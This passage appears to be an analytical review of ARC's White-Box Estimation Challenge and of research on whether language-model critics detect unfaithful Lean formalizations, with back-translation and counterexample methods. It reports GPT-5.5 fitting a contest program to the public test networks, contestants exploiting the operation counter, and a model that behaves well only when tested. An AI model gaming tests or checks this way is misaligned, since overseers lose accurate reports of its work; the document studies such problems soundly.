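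This entry had a mean squared error of 2.416 × 10⁻⁷ on the 50 public test networks, about 2.7 times lower than the sampling baseline. The write-up's ratio of 4.2 compares the baseline's error with the entry's score, which includes a discount for using only 64% of the budget. The discount came from a faster way to multiply matrices, which needs seven multiplications instead of the usual eight and which the program applies five times over. In a test on other networks, this method improved the score by a factor of 1.54 but barely changed the error.

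The program also returns zeros for 30 of the 32 layers, because only the last layer counts towards the score, and returns zeros for everything if the network has a different shape. skye_nygaard discloses all this and calls the entry specialised. Language models wrote much of the code and helped draft the write-up, and skye_nygaard describes the write-up's account of the method as a reading of code that skye_nygaard did not write line by line.

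The entry is an excellent solution to the contest task, but it doesn't address ARC's concern that we can't rely on a network's behaviour on test inputs, because it judges a network entirely by that behaviour. It may even be worse than random sampling in this respect. Its test inputs are public and never change, so someone could train a network to behave well on all of them and badly elsewhere. This weakness doesn't hurt the entry's score because the contest uses random networks, which haven't been trained to do this.

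Contestants soon came close to the limit of this approach. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one of them proved, for an idealised version of the problem, that no fixed set of at most 66,048 points with non-negative weights could reduce the error measure by more than about 0.023%. The proof is a real mathematical result about estimating averages, but it does not help answer the question about human control.

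Team Puffi entered two programs, and the one closer to ARC's interests scored worse. The first program runs the network on the same kind of fixed points and uses formulas to correct the result. It scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. The second avoids sampling and improves on ARC's cumulant method, cutting its error by 77% on a matched set of networks. It scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 18 times worse than the first program and also worse than plain sampling.

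For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, at 1,024 neurons by 16 layers, to make cumulant methods more competitive. The new budget still allows about 65,000 runs. jamesrahenry had compared an analytic method with plain sampling at equal compute and found them almost level at the Phase 1 size, with a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). At a width of 1,024, the analytic method stayed ahead to a depth of about 48 layers or more. The change is defensible, since ARC's results were always about wide networks, and large language models are far wider than they are deep. But if mechanistic methods win Phase 2, the win will be weaker evidence for ARC's expectation than one at a size that wasn't chosen to help them.

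Phase 1 hasn't refuted the expectation either. One contestant tested how well a perfect cumulant-style method could do by giving it the true values of the statistics it normally approximates. It would have scored about 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. The census cited this as evidence that such methods couldn't reach the top, but it compared the score with entries that the organisers later removed. The best remaining score on the public leaderboard was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so the perfect version would have come first, although nobody knows how to get the true values within the budget.

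### The prize for understanding

ARC expected some of this and set aside a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. This is a fifth of each phase's main prize money, and the rest goes to the best scores. Under Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC's staff choose the method they think most improves understanding of white-box estimation for random networks. They are less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation or opaque code optimised by language models. A clever sampling method can still qualify if it uses an interesting observation about structure, and so can model-written code that people can decipher.

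Phase 1 of the contest produced good examples of the concern. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry explains that multiplying one formula's answers by about 0.992 makes them roughly three times better on the contest's measure. Three teams arrived at nearly the same constant, but nobody has been able to derive it. Another contestant, who credited a language model as co-author, designed a program around a learned component that used 61% of the program's compute, but deleting it changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure.

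Contestants must say how much they used models and label any explanation they haven't checked as guesswork. The rule is useful because a model can give a plausible explanation of code when nobody knows how the code actually works.

However, ARC's judgement still depends partly on the score. The guidelines say that ARC will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, and AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) says this means roughly the top ten, possibly more. Team Puffi's second program, which seems close to what ARC wants, would rank much lower.

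### Faults in the scoring

ARC warned from the start that contestants could cheat the software that counts operations. During Phase 1, one contestant found a kind of calculation that the software undercounted, which roughly doubled the effective limit on operations. The contestant reported it and declared the resulting score invalid. Another contestant had audited the standard operations and found no such fault, because the audit didn't cover the case where it occurred. Most contestants who published write-ups used models throughout, so it is hard to tell whether people or models were responsible for the discovery and the miss.

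In a case where the roles are clearer, a contestant noticed that a program written by GPT-5.5 had suddenly improved and asked a different model to check it. The second model found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. The second model succeeded as a critic, but the contestant was already suspicious, much as Bastounis and colleagues were when they asked GPT-6 Astra about a particular lemma.

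People caught other problems by looking at the results. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but a varying number on the public ones, which was very unlikely by chance. Two entries at the top of the leaderboard had errors too small for any published technique to explain. Several contestants had worked out that these entries were probably not genuine, and the organisers removed them when they recalculated the scores.

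For Phase 2, the organisers banned all calculation outside the counter. Automated checks now examine every entry, AI agents may help investigate anything suspicious, and a person reviews whatever remains unresolved. Contestants later reported more faults in the counter. The organisers planned to fix some of them and re-score the affected entries before teams chose their final submissions.

These faults all depart from what the organisers plainly meant. Everyone agrees that an operation should count the same for every contestant and that a program shouldn't memorise the test, so a critic can demonstrate these faults by measurement. The fixed-point entry, however, breaks no rule, and even a perfect count of operations would give it a good score. To object to it, a critic would have to know why ARC wanted the estimates.

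### Results so far

As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published final results for either phase. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and a contestant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The organisers award prizes based on re-runs of each team's chosen entries on newly generated networks, not on the public leaderboard.

The entry left in first place on the Phase 1 public leaderboard had a mean squared error of 3.63 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times lower than the sampling baseline. If the idealised proof is a good guide, a fixed set of 66,048 points could not be this accurate, so the program probably adapts to each network in some way. No published write-up explains how. If the result holds up in the re-run, the program could contain the kind of insight ARC was hoping for, or it could be another clever form of sampling.

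ARC's comments suggest that it hasn't changed its mind. At the July town hall, it still expected cumulant methods to beat sampling at carefully chosen points in the long run, and it described the various forms of sampling as less interesting for research. It also planned to build a strong sampling baseline to test that expectation.

ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic method can always beat random sampling by a logarithmic factor, but this has since been disproved. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that achieve this speedup on several problems, along with a counterexample showing that it isn't always possible. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only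 that a mechanistic method do at least as well as sampling.

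## How well do models judge whether a formal statement says what was meant?

The simplest way to look for an omission is to give a model the original and the restatement and ask whether and how their meanings differ. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on translations of textbook mathematics into Lean, which can settle some of the resulting disputes.

The critic needs to see the original because most faults don't show in the formal statement alone. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran automatic tests on 1,527 labelled Lean statements, looking for counterexamples, contradictory conditions and unnecessary conditions. Of the statements the tests flagged, 88% to 96% were unfaithful, but the tests caught only 5% to 8% of all the unfaithful statements. Most of those they missed were true and consistent statements about the wrong thing.

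### Two judges and a threshold

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. Seven systems had one attempt at each statement. The eighth, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could look up definitions, request a draft from a specialised model and use Lean's error messages to correct its code.

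There were no official Lean versions to compare the results with, so Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well-formed code) and two judges from different model families, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each graded it at least 9 out of 10. The judges read the English statement and the Lean code, with instructions not to be picky and to concentrate on the quantifiers, the logical structure, the key conditions and the kinds of object involved.

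The agent's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the rule accepted only 57.7%. The other systems had smaller gaps, from 1.3 to 21.2 percentage points. Lean's error messages explain much of the agent's gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the rule accepted 45 of them. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the rule accepted 127. The messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but they also raised the number that compiled and failed the rule from 9 to 76. An agent that has to satisfy Lean keeps editing until it does, and some of the edits change the meaning. When the agent had error messages and finished within two steps, the rule accepted 83% of its translations, compared with 11.5% when it took 19 steps or more. (Harder statements also take longer, so the editing may not be the only cause.)

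Human reviewers checked the rule in three audits. One expert read a random sample of 70 of the agent's accepted translations and confirmed 67 (95.7%). Three blinded reviewers, two of them authors of the paper, read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the rule, and the majority confirmed 54 of these rejections (80.6%). The same three then read translations that a different system, Harmonic's Aristotle, had produced for 59 randomly chosen statements. The majority agreed with the rule on 54 of the 59, confirming 44 of its 46 acceptances (95.7%) and 10 of its 13 rejections (76.9%). Six of those rejections didn't depend on the judges, because the translations hadn't compiled. The majority confirmed four of the other seven.

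Auditing the rejections improved on the group's earlier study of 400 statements, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026). In that study, an expert who could see the judges' scores checked only accepted translations and agreed with 97.8% of the acceptances, so the audit couldn't reveal any faithful translations that the judges had wrongly rejected.

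If 3 in 70 of the agent's 131 accepted translations are unfaithful, the judges accepted about six unfaithful translations and caught 54. They therefore missed about 6 of 60, or roughly 10%, rather than the 4% that the 95.7% figure might suggest. They also rejected 13 of about 138 faithful translations, or roughly 9%. In the Aristotle sample, the judges accepted two of the six translations that compiled with a changed meaning, but six is too few to give a reliable rate. The second judge added little protection, because Gemini accepted almost everything that GPT-5.2 accepted.

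One of those two misses is debatable. The textbook problem is to prove that a map between groups is an injective homomorphism, but the Lean version states only that the map is injective. The map comes from Lean's library, where it is a homomorphism by definition. Both judges gave the translation a score of 10, while two of the three reviewers thought it had left something out.

### A translation that changed the meaning

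One of the agent's failures concerns logarithms of complex functions. An analytic function g on a region Z of the complex plane has a logarithm if some analytic function G satisfies g(z) = e^(G(z)) throughout Z. According to the textbook, this happens exactly when g is never zero and maps every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The first condition is not enough on its own. For example, if Z is the plane without zero and g(z) = z, then g is never zero, but it maps a circle around zero to itself. That circle can't shrink to a point without crossing zero, so g has no logarithm.

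The agent translated the loop condition roughly as "for every loop in Z, there is a loop starting at g(x) that can shrink to a point", without requiring the second loop to be the image of the first. A loop that never leaves g(x) always qualifies, so the condition is always true. The theorem then becomes the claim that every analytic function that is never zero has a logarithm, and g(z) = z is a separating example. Both judges gave the translation 4, and the reviewers gave it 5, 4 and 3.

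The translation also wrongly lets loops shrink anywhere in the plane, including across zero, so every loop can shrink to a point. Correcting only the first fault would still leave the condition always true.

The judges disagreed with each other about another failure, and so did the reviewers. The textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent translated this almost word for word. But in Lean's library every square matrix has an inverse, which is defined as zero when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions without containing the identity. Gemini gave the translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. A critic who compares only the wording will find nothing missing, because the omission is in the library's definition of an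 inverse.

### Finding every difference

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, tested whether models could find every fault in a translation, since a critic can correctly reject one after finding a single fault. Four experts linked the corresponding phrases in 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, marked each link as faithful or unfaithful, and marked anything that had no counterpart. Eight models then attempted the same task, and a pair counted as unfaithful if the model marked any part of it as unfaithful.

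GPT-6 Astra was the best at locating faults. Its overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful pairs), but it found every fault in only 34.3% of the unfaithful pairs. It found all the faults in just 4.5% of pairs with two or more, which implies that it found the fault in about 71% of pairs with only one. When there were exactly two, it found only one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other. Astra seems to stop looking for faults once it has a reason to reject the formal statement. Repeated attempts didn't solve the problem, because on average the models missed nearly two thirds of the faults on all three attempts.

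A user of such a critic could fix one fault, resubmit the statement and repeat until the critic accepted it. That would work for the theorem about logarithms if the critic detected the second fault once the first was fixed. But the process stops when the critic accepts the statement, so it fails if the critic misses the last fault.

### When the author is stronger than the critic

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 grade translations that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made in a single attempt without tools. GPT-5.2 accepted each model's translations for 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for its own single attempts. It rejected 54 translations that had compiled, but only four of these rejections were for real errors, one by Astra and three by Opus. In the clearest case, Opus had to count the different abelian groups of a given size, but its code treated them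 all as the same, so its theorem implied that there is only ever one, although there are two of size four.

The count of four comes from two other models: Opus 5.5 reviewed the rejections with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked its conclusions. This is a weakness because Opus was reviewing some of its own work. On 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled, the same procedure found 47 of 57 errors, so it misses about one in six. Correcting for this miss rate would raise the count only from four to about five, and including everything that either reviewer flagged would raise it to eight.

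Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had rejected one model's translation and accepted an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent in nine of these cases. One pair was identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 had scored one copy 10 and the other 2. Many of the other false alarms were about correct translations written in an unusual form. GPT-5.2 also gave reasons that were wrong. For instance, it objected that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the intended permutation, but a short calculation in Lean shows that it is the intended permutation.

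GPT-5.2 didn't need to become a worse judge for this to happen. Let e be the share of an author's translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful translations that the critic misses, and f the share of faithful translations that it rejects. The share of its rejections that are right is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a critic accepts 10% of unfaithful translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, about 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, about 8% of its rejections are correct, even with the same error rates.

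The measurements fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected an estimated 8% of the agent's faithful translations and 11% to 12% of the newer models'. If the rate had stayed at 8%, GPT-5.2 would still have raised about 17 false alarms for each of the newer models, though Astra made one real error and Opus made three.

Asking GPT-5.2 again didn't help much. When Zhang and colleagues had it grade each rejected translation five more times, it repeated 37 of the 50 false alarms, and for two of the four real errors, most of its new grades accepted the translation. Giving it the relevant library definitions made almost no difference. Requiring a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to reject the translation as well still caught all four real errors and removed 20 false alarms, leaving 29.

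Other studies disagree about whether weak critics are too strict or too lenient. In *FormalScience* (2026), a small judge was much stricter than a stronger one. When they disagreed on translations by the two best models, the small judge rejected what the stronger one accepted over 95% of the time. But *SLMJury* (2026) attributes 60% to 65% of the errors of its three best small judges to accepting wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that such acceptances made up at least 70% of judges' errors in 14 of 20 conditions. These judges assessed answers to problems, where a wrong answer can come with a persuasive argument. The proportions also depend on how many answers were wrong.

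Nobody reviewed the roughly 380 translations by Astra and Opus that GPT-5.2 accepted, which is the largest gap in the evidence. We know that a weaker critic raised many false alarms about a stronger author's work, but we don't know how many omissions it missed. An author whose correct translations confuse the critic may also make mistakes that the critic can't recognise.

### Judging item by item

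A critic who gives a single overall grade can overlook one serious fault because everything else is right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *FaithSieve*, a system that looks for the first mistake in a proof written in English. It splits the proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and tries to prove or refute them. It counts the result only if the translation passes a separate check for faithfulness.

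The check lists the conditions and conclusions of the original step and grades how well each one survives, from 1 (unchanged) to 0 (missing or contradicted). It then combines the grades as

S = √(P × C) × H,

where P is the average grade for the conditions and C is the average for the conclusions. H is the average of five broader grades. They cover whether the translation is about the same step and the same objects, whether its implications run in the same direction, whether assumptions and conclusions have kept their roles, and whether it is a real mathematical statement instead of an empty one.

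If a translation reverses an implication but gets full marks for everything else, P and C are both 1 and H is 0.8, so S is still a respectable 0.8. FaithSieve therefore also sets minimum grades for direction, roles and conclusions, so that a high average can't make up for proving the converse, assuming what was to be proved or changing the conclusion. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a judge that similarly marks a whole translation unfaithful if it contains one serious inconsistency.

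FaithSieve's main task is to identify the first wrong step in a proof or report that there is none, and it did this more accurately than a direct reading by the same model. Using GPT-5.4, it was correct on 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 read the proof directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Combining five direct readings raised accuracy on the university-level proofs only to 76.0%, as did using two critics and an adjudicator. However, in a test that measured token use, FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens as a direct reading.

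When Wang and colleagues relaxed the faithfulness check, accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell to 70.9%, slightly below that of a direct reading. Valid Lean proofs did not improve accuracy once the system stopped filtering out those that proved the wrong statement.

But the check is weak at catching unfaithful translations. Two experts reviewed 135 translations without seeing the check's decisions and judged 115 to be faithful. The check had accepted 105 of those, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Six of the 13 were vacuous or trivial, a fault the check is specifically designed to catch. Wang and colleagues report that 89% of the accepted translations were faithful, but accepting all 135 would have given 85%. It is hard to see how a check that stops only 7 of 20 unfaithful translations could improve accuracy by ten points. The 135 translations came from records of earlier runs, so they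 may not be typical of those in the main test.

The results look quite different when expressed as misses and false alarms (some of these figures are calculated from published counts):

| Critic | Unfaithful versions missed | Faithful versions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges on the agent's translations (Zhang and colleagues) | about 6 of 60 | 13 of about 138 |
| Two judges on Aristotle's translations (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 of 6 | 3 of 47 |
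| One judge, Qwen3.5-122B (Che and colleagues) | 13% | about 20% |
| FaithSieve's itemised check (Wang and colleagues) | 13 of 20 | 10 of 115 |

These critics were tested on different statements, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that even an itemised check can miss most of the faults in a sample.

### What carries over to alignment

A critic of an alignment restatement could use the same methods, comparing the two versions item by item and treating some faults as fatal however good the rest is. For example, if the list for the no-coincidence conjecture included "an algorithm could use the explanation", the critic would have a good chance of noticing that the conjecture doesn't require anyone to be able to find an explanation. But someone would first have to state the concern precisely enough to put that item on the list.

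Omissions in textbook translations are mostly confined to one place that a critic can point to, such as a missing condition or a changed quantifier. In alignment, they are often spread across the whole restatement. Any critic that compared the White-Box Estimation Challenge with ARC's concern would immediately notice that the contest uses untrained networks. Deciding whether this matters is harder, and textbook translations rarely test that kind of judgement.

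Textbook theorems also have a more settled meaning than alignment concerns, but experts still disagree about whether a translation is faithful. Pairs of reviewers in the Aristotle audit agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations, and *FormalRx* (2026) notes that experts often disagree about what counts as a misalignment between the informal and formal versions. In the cases described above, they disagreed about how much the Lean version had to spell out, not about the theorem itself. People who share an alignment concern may disagree about what the concern is.

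Models handle ambiguous originals badly. Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text and assumptions from 146 pairs, which left 85 undecidable because the English had more than one reasonable reading. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of these as undecidable, and usually chose a reading and gave a firm verdict. When told which reading to use, it was nearly always right. Alignment concerns often have several reasonable readings, so a critic could easily give a confident verdict on a version of the concern that the people who hold it would reject.

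Several of the textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation* are false as printed. Opus added the missing conditions to some of them, while Astra translated them literally. GPT-5.2 rejected three of Opus's repairs and scored Astra's literal versions 10, but it did the opposite on another statement. A researcher who formalises a loosely worded concern will often have to choose between repairing it and translating it literally, and a critic needs to know whether repairs are allowed.

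Faithful restatements are probably much rarer in alignment. All of ARC's rejected drafts lost something important, and the published conjecture has gaps too. Suppose that 90 out of 100 alignment restatements have an omission, and that a critic misses 10% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the faithful ones. It would reject 82 restatements, 81 of them correctly, and accept 18, of which only nine would be faithful. Researchers could trust this critic's objections but not its approval.

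## Does translating a statement back into plain language expose omissions?

A critic that compares English with Lean knows what the code is supposed to mean, so it can easily read that meaning into the code. Back-translation tries to prevent this by having one model describe the code and another compare the description with the original. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, do it in three steps:

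1. They strip the comments from the Lean statement, leaving only the code.
2. A model that hasn't seen the original reads the statement and every definition it uses. It then describes the statement in English, listing the variables, conditions and symbols separately.
3. Another model compares this description with the original and decides whether they agree, differ or leave room for doubt. It also receives any conditions that the source set out earlier and didn't repeat.

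Models also seem to be better at describing formal statements than at writing them, which is why the pipeline in *FMC* (2025) for translating competition problems into Lean relies on back-translation. Mei and Douglas say that a single model may detect a discrepancy and then dismiss it, and that two models working separately are less likely to do so.

Back-translation also helps people who can't read Lean. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a school problem about a sequence in which S_n is the sum of the first n terms and 2S_n/n + n = 2a_n + 1. The task is to prove that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that each term differs from the last by the same amount. One model's Lean version included this conclusion among the assumptions. In English, the theorem becomes "if the sequence is arithmetic, and so on, then it is arithmetic", which is plainly circular. A tool called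 claimcheck, described by fernanda in *New open tool*, applies the same idea to software. It uses a model to translate proved claims about a program back into English, without showing the model the original requirement, and flags any mismatch between the translation and the requirement.

### How a translation can hide a fault

A translator may hide a fault by assuming the usual meaning. Another Lean version of the same school problem numbered the terms from 0, so S_n became a_0 + … + a_(n−1) instead of a_1 + … + a_n. The difference between consecutive terms is always 1 in the original, but in the Lean version it is 1/2 from a_1 to a_2 and 2/3 from a_2 to a_3, so the sequence isn't arithmetic and the theorem is false. A translator could naturally describe either sum as "the sum of the first n terms", which would hide the fault because the original uses the same words.

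Models make silent changes of this kind when translating into Lean. Besides the wrong proof that was corrected in translation, Bastounis and colleagues describe a correct proof that GPT-6 Astra replaced with a different argument, leaving out a change of basis. Nobody appears to have measured how often models make such changes when translating Lean back into plain language.

A translator may also rely on the name of a definition without reading its body. In the earlier theorem about sets of matrices, for example, a description that said only "inverse" would hide Lean's unusual definition. Supplying the definitions helps only if the model uses them. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* instructs its judge to read each statement as Lean interprets it, and explains that when a name has several definitions, Lean uses the one whose arguments fit. If an alignment theorem defined an "honest" system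 as one that never contradicts itself, a translation about "honest systems" would hide the weakest part of the restatement.

Even an accurate translation may not make a statement's consequences obvious. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give three Lean versions of the sentence "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". One reverses two quantifiers, so it means only that for every point y in the set, there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. Choosing x = y proves this immediately. The judge has to recognise that the translated sentence is trivial, even though it sounds much like the original.

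Another version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. The original sentence leaves out the condition too, so the most accurate back-translation matches it word for word, and comparing the two can't reveal the omission.

### Back-translating ARC's first draft

The first draft of the no-coincidence conjecture shows how this could happen with an alignment concern. Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to capture the idea that when a circuit has a very surprising property, someone can point out structure inside the circuit that explains the property to a verifier. An accurate back-translation of the draft would be:

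> There is an efficient algorithm that reads a circuit and a short piece of supporting information. For every circuit that outputs 1 on all inputs, some piece of supporting information makes the algorithm accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no piece of supporting information makes it accept.

This reads as faithful because it has a surprising property, supporting information that could describe the structure, a verifier, and a condition that prevents the verifier from accepting everything. A judge that checked for each part of the concern would find them all.

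But a verifier that only samples inputs could also fit this description. The draft never requires the verifier to use the supporting information, and the back-translation correctly includes no such requirement. A string of bits doesn't have to explain anything, so a translator that wrote "explanation" instead of "supporting information" would make the omission even harder to see.

The draft's other fault is that random circuits are often constant anyway. No translation could reveal this, because it is a fact about circuits that the draft doesn't mention. A strong judge might still find either fault, but it would have to work out what satisfies the draft rather than just compare two texts.

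### How well it has worked

Back-translation performed very poorly in some early results. Herald, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, had a reported accuracy of 97% on a standard set of competition problems, measured by back-translation. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, reproduced this figure, then checked the translations by hand and found that only 67% were correct. Since 33% were wrong and back-translation had rejected only 3%, it missed at least 30 of every 33 errors.

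Yu and colleagues compared back-translation with direct judging, using DeepSeek-V3 for both. Back-translation had 93% precision and 50% recall, while direct judging had 73% precision and 100% recall. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are for identifying faithful statements or unfaithful ones, and its remarks support both readings. So back-translation either rejected half of the faithful statements or missed half of the unfaithful ones.

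Mohammad and Sheikh used back-translation as a baseline on DriftBench, a collection of Lean statements, many with deliberately introduced errors. At a 3% false-alarm rate, back-translation detected 58.9% of the errors, while a direct judge detected 63.3%. Back-translation also cost twice as much. It detected fewer changed quantifiers (66% against 74%) and fewer missing or altered conditions (61% against 67%), but about as many errors in the types of objects (40% against 42%). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.66, against 0.71 for the judge. These scores don't quite match the detection rates, which imply F1 scores of about 0.73 and 0.76.

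Direct judging and back-translation can also reject similar shares of statements while disagreeing about individual ones. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, applied both methods to Lean versions of three bodies of textbook mathematics. They asked whether each formal statement implied the original and vice versa, and accepted formal statements that were equivalent or stronger. Direct judging rejected 42%, 25% and 18% of the statements in the three collections, and back-translation rejected 40%, 26% and 19%.

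The two methods agreed on 72.6%, 74.7% and 78.4% of the statements in the three collections, which Meek and colleagues find somewhat reassuring because the methods used judges from different model families. But if the methods had rejected statements independently at their actual rates, they would still have agreed on about 52%, 62% and 70%. In the last collection, agreement was therefore only about eight points better than chance.

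Back-translation also classified 11% to 14% of the statements as stronger than the original, compared with 1% to 4% for direct judging. A translator that leaves out conditions would cause this, because a theorem with fewer conditions looks stronger. It would also cause misses, since the rules accept stronger statements. But the human check covered only the direct judge, so we can't tell which method was right when they disagreed.

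### Adding tests that don't depend on reading

Mei and Douglas combine back-translation with other checks in a system they developed while formalizing a large online reference work on special functions in Lean. GPT-5.5 compares each statement directly with its source. Gemini 3.1 Pro also translates the statement back into English, and GPT-5.5 judges the result. Two mechanical checks follow where they apply. The system blocks a statement if any check finds a problem.

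The numerical check converts the Lean statement into calculations and compares the two sides at points where the statement should hold. The vacuity check looks for suspiciously easy proofs. It also replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's conditions contradict each other.

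The combined system missed fewer faults than GPT-5.5 did by direct reading, but it rejected many more statements labelled correct. These counts follow from the published results:

| Test set | Faults missed, GPT-5.5 alone | Faults missed, combined | Correct statements rejected, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements rejected, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions (Mei and Douglas) | 28 of 289 | 5 of 289 | 32 of 182 | 82 of 182 |
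| Textbook statements (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 of 106 | 3 of 106 | 28 of 245 | 94 of 245 |
| ProofNet, undergraduate mathematics | 26 of 204 | 14 of 204 | 13 of 163 | 24 of 163 |

The special-functions set favours the combined system because the numerical or vacuity check had already found 76 of the set's errors. On ProofNet, which is a fairer test, the system missed roughly half as many errors but raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

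The labels on the textbook statements from Zhang and colleagues come from GPT-5.2's grades, and some of the labels are wrong. When experts reviewed the combined system's objections to statements labelled correct, they found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms. But 43 of the 61 defects were in the textbook's own statement, so the Lean version may be faithful to the textbook even though the objection is useful.

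Mei and Douglas also ran the system on 621 unlabeled statements from six research projects. It flagged 373 of them, and the review found 205 real defects and 149 false alarms.

Back-translation did less well on omissions than on other faults. It caught 152 of the 160 statements that Mei and Douglas had deliberately altered, while direct reading caught 155. It found every wrong object, wrong index and impossible condition, but only 7 of the 12 alterations that removed part of the source's content. Direct reading caught all 12. The combined system caught 11, apparently because its direct reading came from a separate run. Twelve is a small sample, but omissions are the kind of fault that matters most here, and this result gives no reason to prefer back-translation for finding them.

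Back-translation's other results were mixed. It caught 13 of 17 errors from the project's history, while direct reading caught 15. It flagged 9 of 40 library statements, then 12 of the same 40 after the variables were renamed without changing the meaning. It also flagged six of seven statements that reproduced misprints in the reference work, and all seven corrected versions. It cost about $0.065 per statement, nearly twice as much as direct reading.

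The numerical check was more precise where it could be used. On the textbook statements, it objected to 41 that carried a "correct" label, and all 41 had real defects. One claimed that for a function f that is well behaved on the unit disk and not zero at the origin, a single constant C satisfies

|1 − (the first m + 1 terms of f's Taylor series)/f(0)| ≤ C|z|^(m+1)

for every m and every z in the disk. With f(z) = e^z and m = 1, the left side is |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. The Lean version translated this false claim faithfully, and every critic that relied on reading accepted it. The numerical check has its own blind spot, because it can't notice that a statement covers too few cases if it holds at all the points tested.

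The vacuity check found a fault that every other method had missed, including back-translation, which had passed the statement as faithful. The theorem was about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, in one quarter of the complex plane. The source orders these zeros by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version ordered them by their real part, starting with the smallest. The zeros come in mirrored pairs, x + iy and y + ix, and some have real parts arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no smallest real part and nothing can satisfy the theorem's conditions.

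To repair this theorem, the Lean version has to restore the source's ordering and also exclude the mirror image in each pair of zeros. The two zeros are equally far from the origin, but the theorem's formula fits only one of them. A critic that compared the wording could report the changed ordering and still miss the need to exclude the mirror images.

Researchers could adapt both mechanical checks to ARC's first draft. They could generate small random circuits of the intended kind and run each one on every input, which would show how many always output 1. They could also delete the supporting information from a proposed proof and see whether the verifier still works, which would expose the sampling trick. The second check needs a proof, but proofs are becoming easier to produce. Neither check works on a concern that exists only in words, such as the worry that a model behaves well only when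 it detects that it is being tested. Someone has to restate the concern first. The checks can then find faults in the restatement, but they can't show that it covers everything people were worried about.

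## Can models find cases where the restatement and the concern come apart?

If a critic finds a case that clearly passes under the restatement but fails under the concern, the restatement is unfaithful, however unreliable the critic is. Readers can check the case themselves, so it is easier to trust than a verdict the critic reaches by comparing the two texts.

Language models have become very good at the related task of finding mathematical counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. A separating example instead shows that a statement doesn't fully capture the original concern, even if the statement is true.

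### What the Jacobian counterexample required

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). The conjecture is about functions that move every point of space to a new point using polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squashes space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function can always undo the first. Alpöge's function moves (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

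(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (1, −1, 5), (−1, 2, 8) and (0, 2, −16) all to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. The Jacobian conjecture could still be true in two dimensions.

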